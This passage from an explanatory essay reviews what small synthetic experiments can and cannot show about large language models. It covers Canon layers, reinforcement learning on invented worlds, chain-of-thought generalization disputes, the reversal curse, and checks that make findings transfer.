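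A related prediction, about which architectures Canon helps most, held up less well than Part 4.2 suggests. On the synthetic tasks, Canon helped GLA most and Mamba2 least. In the large runs, the gains in training loss followed the same order at every model size. But on the benchmark average at 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points, as much as GLA and more than GDN's 0.5.

The prediction about retrieval held up. In the test, models read the birth years of five people and had to recall one of the years. Every model scored at least 99.1% when the prompt contained nothing else. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text mixed in, transformers stayed at 99.5% or higher, while linear models fell to between 72 and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3%. Most of the linear models still matched or beat the ordinary transformer of the same size on benchmark averages, so those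 averages did not reveal the weakness.

The synthetic tasks predicted which design would do better, but not by how much. A two- to fourfold gain in reasoning depth does not imply a 30% saving in tokens or a one-point gain on benchmarks, both of which Part 4.2 reported for the first time.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the prediction about GLA and GDN came before the larger runs. The first version of Part 4.1, with the transformer results, dates from May 2025, and Allen-Zhu released the large transformers that July. But the synthetic results on GDN were added after a conference had accepted the paper, and the current text already mentions the larger runs.

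The large runs took 7,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours, compared with 10 to 128 for a synthetic run. Allen-Zhu puts the difference at a factor of 100 to 1,000. A reliable synthetic comparison needs many runs, and he tests each design at a dozen combinations of size and difficulty and at several learning rates. This reduces the compute saved per conclusion, but a single large run still uses more compute than dozens of small ones.

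### Evidence from other groups

Both papers come from one author, who designed the tasks, the layers and the large runs. Part 4.1 went through peer review for NeurIPS 2025, but reviewers don't repeat experiments. The code and all the transformer models are public, so other groups can check the results. A run with 1.3 billion parameters takes about a sixth of the computing time of the largest runs.

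Thinking Machines Lab has since used a similar design in Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters released in 2026. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes its short convolution over the current token and the ones before it, and Raschka notes that every layer block contains such convolutions. Their positions partly overlap with those in Part 4.1. Their use in a model this large suggests that the developers found them useful, but the idea could have come from older designs, and their presence in Inkling doesn't show how much they help.

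LFM2 developer mlechner gives more direct evidence in *Flipping the Script*, reporting that removing all short convolutions caused a significant drop on some internal tests. The tests aren't public, and the account comes from someone who helped build the models, but it supports the general claim that models benefit from some low-compute way of mixing neighboring tokens.

*Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) treats Canon as one of several such methods and argues for replacing it with short-window attention, whose weights adapt to the content. None of these sources repeats the comparison in Part 4.2, so the estimated size of the gain still depends on Allen-Zhu's runs.

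### Two-hop questions in the prompt

The most surprising result in Part 4.2 concerns a very simple two-hop question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The question is when one of these other three was born. The prompt is about 100 tokens long and ends just before the year, so the model has to answer immediately. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

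After a trillion tokens of training, nearly every model was within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, with or without Canon. A model would get this score if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise (0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5). Most of the advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Allen-Zhu reports that neither other wordings nor models that combine attention with linear layers helped, though he doesn't publish those runs.

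The failure is not evidence of a fixed limit of transformers. On Depo, transformers with Canon and fewer than 100 million parameters learned to follow 16 links, and Greenblatt's tests show that newer commercial models can often chain two stored facts in one forward pass. The small models were trained on exactly this skill, with questions covering every number of hops from one upward. Web text apparently provides much less training in it. The test was also strict, since the models that failed it had not been trained to follow instructions and saw no solved examples.

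A synthetic score therefore measures how readily a design learns a skill from suitable examples. It doesn't predict whether a model trained on web text will have the skill. The large runs could neither confirm nor refute the prediction that transformers learn multi-hop questions faster than linear models, because almost every model was guessing.

Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples to the training data well before the model has trained on a trillion tokens, because earlier parts of the series found some skills hard to add after pretraining. The advice is plausible, but none of the 64 runs tested it.

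### Reinforcement learning on fictional worlds

Models can also be trained on synthetic questions after pretraining. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their main dataset, PhantomWiki, consists of small worlds of 25 invented people, each with a short article about their family, friends and hobbies. A typical question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching. The prompt contains all 25 articles, and answering a question takes one to nine hops.

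In separate experiments, Kabra and colleagues trained models on arithmetic word problems, questions about how two people in a family tree are related, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Each model trained on 10,000 questions. The models wrote out their reasoning, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

They then tested the models on five multi-hop benchmarks, most of which draw on Wikipedia or Wikidata. The prompts included the relevant passages and some irrelevant ones. Scores rose on all five, and the smallest models gained most. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B improved its F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one, by 56 to 131%. These are relative gains, which look large when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 0.20 to 0.46 would be a gain of 130%.

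The invented worlds share no facts with the benchmarks, so the models can't have picked up the answers during this training. Improvement could still come from recalling facts learned in pretraining. One of the five benchmarks makes this less likely, because its makers rewrote the questions to remove facts a model might have memorized. Kabra and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning contained correct intermediate answers more often as training progressed. This fits their claim that the models learned to combine facts, but the models may already have been able to do this and only begun to do it more consistently.

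The type of training mattered. Fine-tuning the models to imitate correct, rule-generated solutions improved their scores on the synthetic questions but not on the real benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on real benchmark questions worked better than on synthetic ones, so the advantage of synthetic questions is that they are almost free and unlimited in supply.

These gains don't contradict Allen-Zhu's warning about leaving reasoning until after pretraining. His two-hop test requires an immediate answer, while Kabra and colleagues' models could write down each intermediate person. The gains show that later training can improve written reasoning, but not whether it can improve reasoning within a single forward pass.

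### Why easy questions help

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically when rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to reason in steps, in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains and names a starting point on one of them, and the model has to find the end of that chain. It may write down as many intermediate points as it likes, and it earns a reward if it reaches the correct end first.

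A proof under standard assumptions in complexity theory shows that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for chains of every length if it must answer immediately. A single layer is enough if the model can write out intermediate steps. The obvious method is to follow the links forward, but nothing in the training favors this shorter route, and a model that mostly wanders backward on the right chain also earns the reward eventually.

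Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to step forward along a chain, provided that enough training examples start near the chain's end. The model then also handles longer distances than it trained on. If every example starts far from the end, the model barely changes, even after training for a time exponential in the chain's length.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose an untrained model steps forward 90% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. From three steps away, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of avoiding every jump and earns the reward about 86% of the time. From 30 steps away, those figures fall to 4% and 52%, and the model would earn the reward 50% of the time by chance. At that distance, a slightly higher probability of stepping forward hardly changes how often the model earns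 the reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

The proof assumes a simplified form of attention and a model that already prefers forward steps to backward ones. To see whether the conclusion holds more widely, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. They tested it on the hardest level, 15:

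| Training questions | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did much better on the hardest questions when it was trained on easier ones, even if the training data contained no hard questions. A greater variety of questions could have produced the same result, so another comparison used training sets with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest questions. Including easy questions still helped substantially. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

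These results support the practical advice better than they support the theorem. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe training on hard questions alone as a complete failure to generalize, but the model trained that way still got 52.9% right. The equations also differ from the chains in the proof, and both pretrained models are small. The advice does match the design of the other synthetic datasets, Depo and PhantomWiki, which both mix one-hop questions with much longer ones. Easy questions aren't enough by themselves, however, since models trained only on very simple equations also failed at the hardest level.

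## What a synthetic result can and cannot show

Researchers use small synthetic experiments to support four kinds of claim about language models. Applying each kind to a large model trained on ordinary text requires a different assumption.

The weakest claim a synthetic result can support is that a type of model can do a task. For example, Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer learned to multiply four-digit numbers once training rewarded it for predicting the running sum. One success proves such a claim, and a larger transformer can usually represent whatever a smaller one can. To conclude that a large language model actually does the same thing, we also have to assume that training on ordinary text leads to a similar solution.

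Claims about mechanism describe how a model does something. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds numbers by treating them as angles. Such a claim applies to a large model only if that model learned the same algorithm. Even small networks that complete the same addition table perfectly can use different algorithms, known as the Clock and the Pizza, so researchers have to check by intervening in the large model itself.

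Other experiments are meant to show that a property of the data causes a behavior. Allen-Zhu and Li changed only how much the wording and order of their biographies varied, and this largely determined whether a model could answer questions about the people in them. The result extends to web text only if that text also lacks such variation and nothing else in it makes up for the lack.

The hardest claim to support is that models of this kind cannot do something. Balesni and colleagues' models never learned to combine two invented facts from separate documents without written steps, but one could do it when the second fact was natural. Failures in one setting rule out an ability only if no other data, size, training method or design would have produced it. A mathematical proof can rule out an ability without testing every option. Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof about following chains in one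 forward pass also covers large models, but not models that write out their steps.

### The chain-of-thought "mirage"

A dispute about chains of thought shows how easily these claims run together. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written reasoning works only on questions close to the training data. (They are not the group that studied the order in which models learn digits.)

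In their task, a model receives a string of letters and a list of instructions. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, F1 and F2, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and scored the intermediate steps and the answers separately:

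| Instructions in training | Instructions in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | Same as in training | 100% | 100% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 only | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the model rotates the letters correctly once but fails to rotate them again. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it copies the most similar pattern from training, F1 followed by F2. It repeats this pattern in the last row too, but its answers there are right because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result.

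Changing the length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters completely right, and often added or dropped letters so that the output had four. Models trained on a single number of steps failed on others.

Zhao and colleagues originally concluded that chain of thought is "not a mechanism for genuine logical inference" but a sophisticated form of pattern matching, as quoted in an August blog post (*Researchers from Arizona State University*, 2025). The revised paper, published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, acknowledges that letter strings may not capture the richness and ambiguity of natural language, but it still describes chain of thought as a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

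In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones. He also argues that following fixed instructions is computation, whereas reasoning requires choosing between approaches and changing direction when one fails. Reasoning models do this in ordinary language, with phrases such as "wait", and the letter task does not allow this. Finally, he says the paper should have compared the models with people, who also reason badly outside their own field.

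The revised paper partly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter task. Both got every familiar combination right, but only 8.52% and 0.01% of the new ones, respectively. After training on two-step problems, neither solved any one-step problems, and they scored 0% and 0.26% on three-step problems. A comparison with people might not help Goedecke either, since someone who has worked out what F1 does could easily do it twice.

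The training data explains the failure better than model size does. In the second row of the table, whenever F1 was the first instruction in training, F2 was the second. A model could therefore ignore the second instruction in those cases and still reach the same training loss. In the last row, it never had to read the instructions at all. Some of the other tests included an instruction that never appeared in training. A label like F2 is arbitrary, so nobody could know what it means without an example or an explanation, and the 0% score on these tests is not evidence about reasoning.

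A later experiment supports this explanation. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained a transformer with about 180,000 parameters on chains of two operations, such as AND followed by a shift of the binary digits. The model had to infer both operations from example numbers and apply the second to a new number. Each training run used 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of seven operations. On the four missing pairs analyzed in detail, average accuracy was between 28% and 73%. It fell to between 6% and 33% when the training examples left out the intermediate calculations, so written steps helped the model with combinations it had never seen. The tasks are too different to compare scores directly, but the result shows that a small model can learn to combine familiar operations in new ways. Training on 48 pairs also pushes a model to use both instructions much more strongly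 than training on three does.

Evidence from natural language is more favorable to Zhao and colleagues. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B to transform English sentences, for example by making them passive or turning them into questions. The model had trouble with new combinations of transformations and did better when given the result of the first transformation. But there were only about 500 examples of each combination, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to fine-tuning on small datasets.

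Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. But if the test uses only combinations that never occur in training, Δ is 1. The right-hand side is then at least 2B, although the loss can never exceed B. The theorem is true in this case whatever the model does, even if it has learned the rule perfectly, so it gives no reason to expect failure.

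The experiments show that models trained to imitate written steps on very few combinations can fail on one left out of training, even at 14 billion parameters, but they don't show that large reasoning models' chains of thought have the same limit. Those models learn from far more varied problems, and their training usually includes reinforcement learning. The gains Kabra and colleagues found carried over to real benchmarks with reinforcement learning but not with imitation, and Ran-Milo and colleagues' model solved most of the problems that were harder than any in its training.

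A model could solve new kinds of problems even if many of its written steps were useless, so its success doesn't show that the steps affect its answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of large open reasoning models in which 30 to 60% of the steps had little effect on answers to mathematics questions.

### Why a result may not transfer

The letter task is an extreme example of data without the variety of natural text. Lake and Baroni had shown that variety can matter a lot, since adding a few dozen combinations raised accuracy on new "jump" commands from near zero to fairly high. Most synthetic datasets also make every fact about equally common, unlike web text. This difference may be why large models' scores on two-hop questions lie between the near-perfect and near-zero results typical of small transformers.

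A small model usually learns one skill in isolation, whereas a language model learns thousands together. This can make a synthetic result too optimistic. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored far fewer useful facts when most of the training text was about other people, and Zhang and Chen's models learned to combine facts reliably only when they didn't also have to predict all the other tokens. It can also make a result too pessimistic. Cai and colleagues' models could add longer numbers when they were also trained on subtraction, and general pretraining helped in a similar way.

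Small scale can hide an ability that appears later. GPT-4 failed most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half correctly. Small scale can also hide a benefit. Canon layers showed no clear gain for transformers in Allen-Zhu's first test on web text but a consistent gain in his larger runs. Scale was not the only difference in either comparison.

Finally, the experimenter chooses the task, the settings and the number of runs, and these choices can reverse the conclusion. In another experiment that shows this, Gray trained two-layer transformers on a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray left out the training signal wherever one particular pattern occurred. The model could still learn the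 result for that pattern indirectly, because a wrong guess led to errors in later rows.

After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had learned the missing result. When Gray trained for 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the patterns that had failed at first. Someone who trained a single network for 50 passes would have had a 90% chance of seeing it fail, and might have concluded that transformers can't learn the missing result.

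Training settings matter for pretrained models too. When Chen and colleagues updated all of LLaMA3-8B's weights, it failed even on transformations it had seen in training. It did much better with LoRA, which trained only 0.52% of the parameters. For the letter task, Zhao and colleagues found that packing several strings into each training text, instead of padding it, improved performance on new lengths. A failure to generalize may therefore come from the training setup rather than the model.

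### How authors limit their claims

Gray's experiment with cells is a good example of a claim that a model can do something. Suppose the missing pattern is 110, which should give 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 010, 100 and 111, all give 1. Methods that predict from the most similar known patterns therefore get it wrong, and Gray proves this for several standard ones. The transformers that succeeded must have done something else.

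Gray concludes that the experiment proves that "the architecture can compute absent functions, not that any particular LLM does so". He adds that it doesn't show whether training on natural language has the same effect or whether larger models will keep improving. The phrase "never seen" in his title is accurate only in the sense that the model never receives the missing result as a training target. Two consecutive steps of the simulation contain enough information to work it out. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that transformers can only predict by similarity, but it doesn't show that they can discover rules that have left no trace in their data.

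*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) studies a question related to the reversal curse, the difficulty of going from a fact back to a name. Sahasrabudhe paired random eight-character strings to test whether transformers find one direction harder even when language plays no part. In one version, five different strings lead to each target. In the forward direction, each string has one right answer, so the lowest possible loss is 0. In the backward direction, each target has five equally good answers, so even a perfect model has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. To compare the two directions, Sahasrabudhe subtracted each one's minimum loss from its measured loss.

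A GPT-2 model trained from scratch had a remaining loss of 0.91 going forward and 2.07 going backward, a gap of 1.16. The gap was 0.22 for a simple network that doesn't write its answer one token at a time. When each target had only one source, neither network showed a notable gap. Sahasrabudhe says that the results don't explain reversal failures in natural language, show that transformers can't learn backward mappings, or extend to large-scale training, and calls it "inappropriate" to apply them to natural language tasks.

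These limits are necessary. When Sahasrabudhe started from a pretrained GPT-2 instead of random weights, the gap fell from 1.16 to 0.06. He also trained the models directly on the backward direction, whereas the reversal curse appears when a model has trained only on the forward direction. The two directions differ in more than their minimum loss, because the model had to learn to write 8,000 different strings going forward and 40,000 going backward. The gap was much smaller in the simple network, which suggests that the number of strings doesn't fully explain it. Each configuration used one fixed random seed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

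### The case for synthetic experiments

Experiments on natural data also have problems. Sahasrabudhe lists three that affect studies of the reversal curse: text may describe a relationship more often in one direction than the other, grammar favors a particular word order, and some names are much more common than others. Any of these could make one direction easier, so a researcher who finds a difference between the two directions in a large language model can't easily tell which of them caused it.

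Contamination is even harder to exclude because, as Gray points out, when a large model produces something apparently new, we can rarely show that nothing similar was in its training data. His small experiment ruled out prediction by similarity more clearly than a larger one on natural text would have.

Sahasrabudhe compares his experiment to a wind tunnel, where engineers study airflow around a model aircraft without interference from changing weather. Like a wind tunnel, a synthetic task helps isolate causes. If an effect remains after an experimenter removes grammar, meaning and differences in word frequency, none of these is necessary for it. But engineers also have well-tested rules for converting measurements on a small model into predictions for a full-sized aircraft. Researchers have no comparable rules for most findings about small transformers, so they usually have to test large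 transformers as well.

### Checks that make a finding more credible

No single check establishes that a synthetic result will transfer, but each can exclude a particular way of being wrong:

| Check | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Several random seeds and longer training | An unlucky run, or one that stopped too early |
| A solver that works from the same information | Questions that nobody could answer |
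| Simple baselines | A shortcut that produces the right answers |
| More varied training data | A failure caused only by narrow data |
| A second, unrelated task | A peculiarity of the first task |
| Interventions on inputs or activations | A correlation that the model doesn't use |
| Several model sizes and a pretrained model | An effect limited to small models or random starting weights |
| A prediction published before the large run | Selecting predictions after seeing the results |
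| Repetition by another group | Mistakes and choices specific to one team |

The most useful checks depend on the claim. Baselines matter most for a claim that a model can do something, because the main risk is that the task was easier than it looked. Testing a claim that models cannot do something requires many seeds, long training, varied data and a range of model sizes, since any of these might turn the failure into a success.

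Claims about mechanism need interventions, which can be as simple as changing the input. In his task with chains of operations, Gray replaced only the input numbers that reveal the second operation with numbers that fit a different one. The model named the new operation 77 to 100% of the time. When he instead changed the numbers that reveal the first operation, the model still named the second correctly 94 to 100% of the time. These results rule out that the model had merely memorized which operations tend to occur together, but they don't show which internal steps it uses to identify them.

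To show that a property of the data causes a behavior in large models, researchers can change that property in ordinary training text and keep everything else the same. If this is too expensive, they can at least publish the synthetic result with a specific prediction, including the size of the expected effect, before anyone trains the large model.
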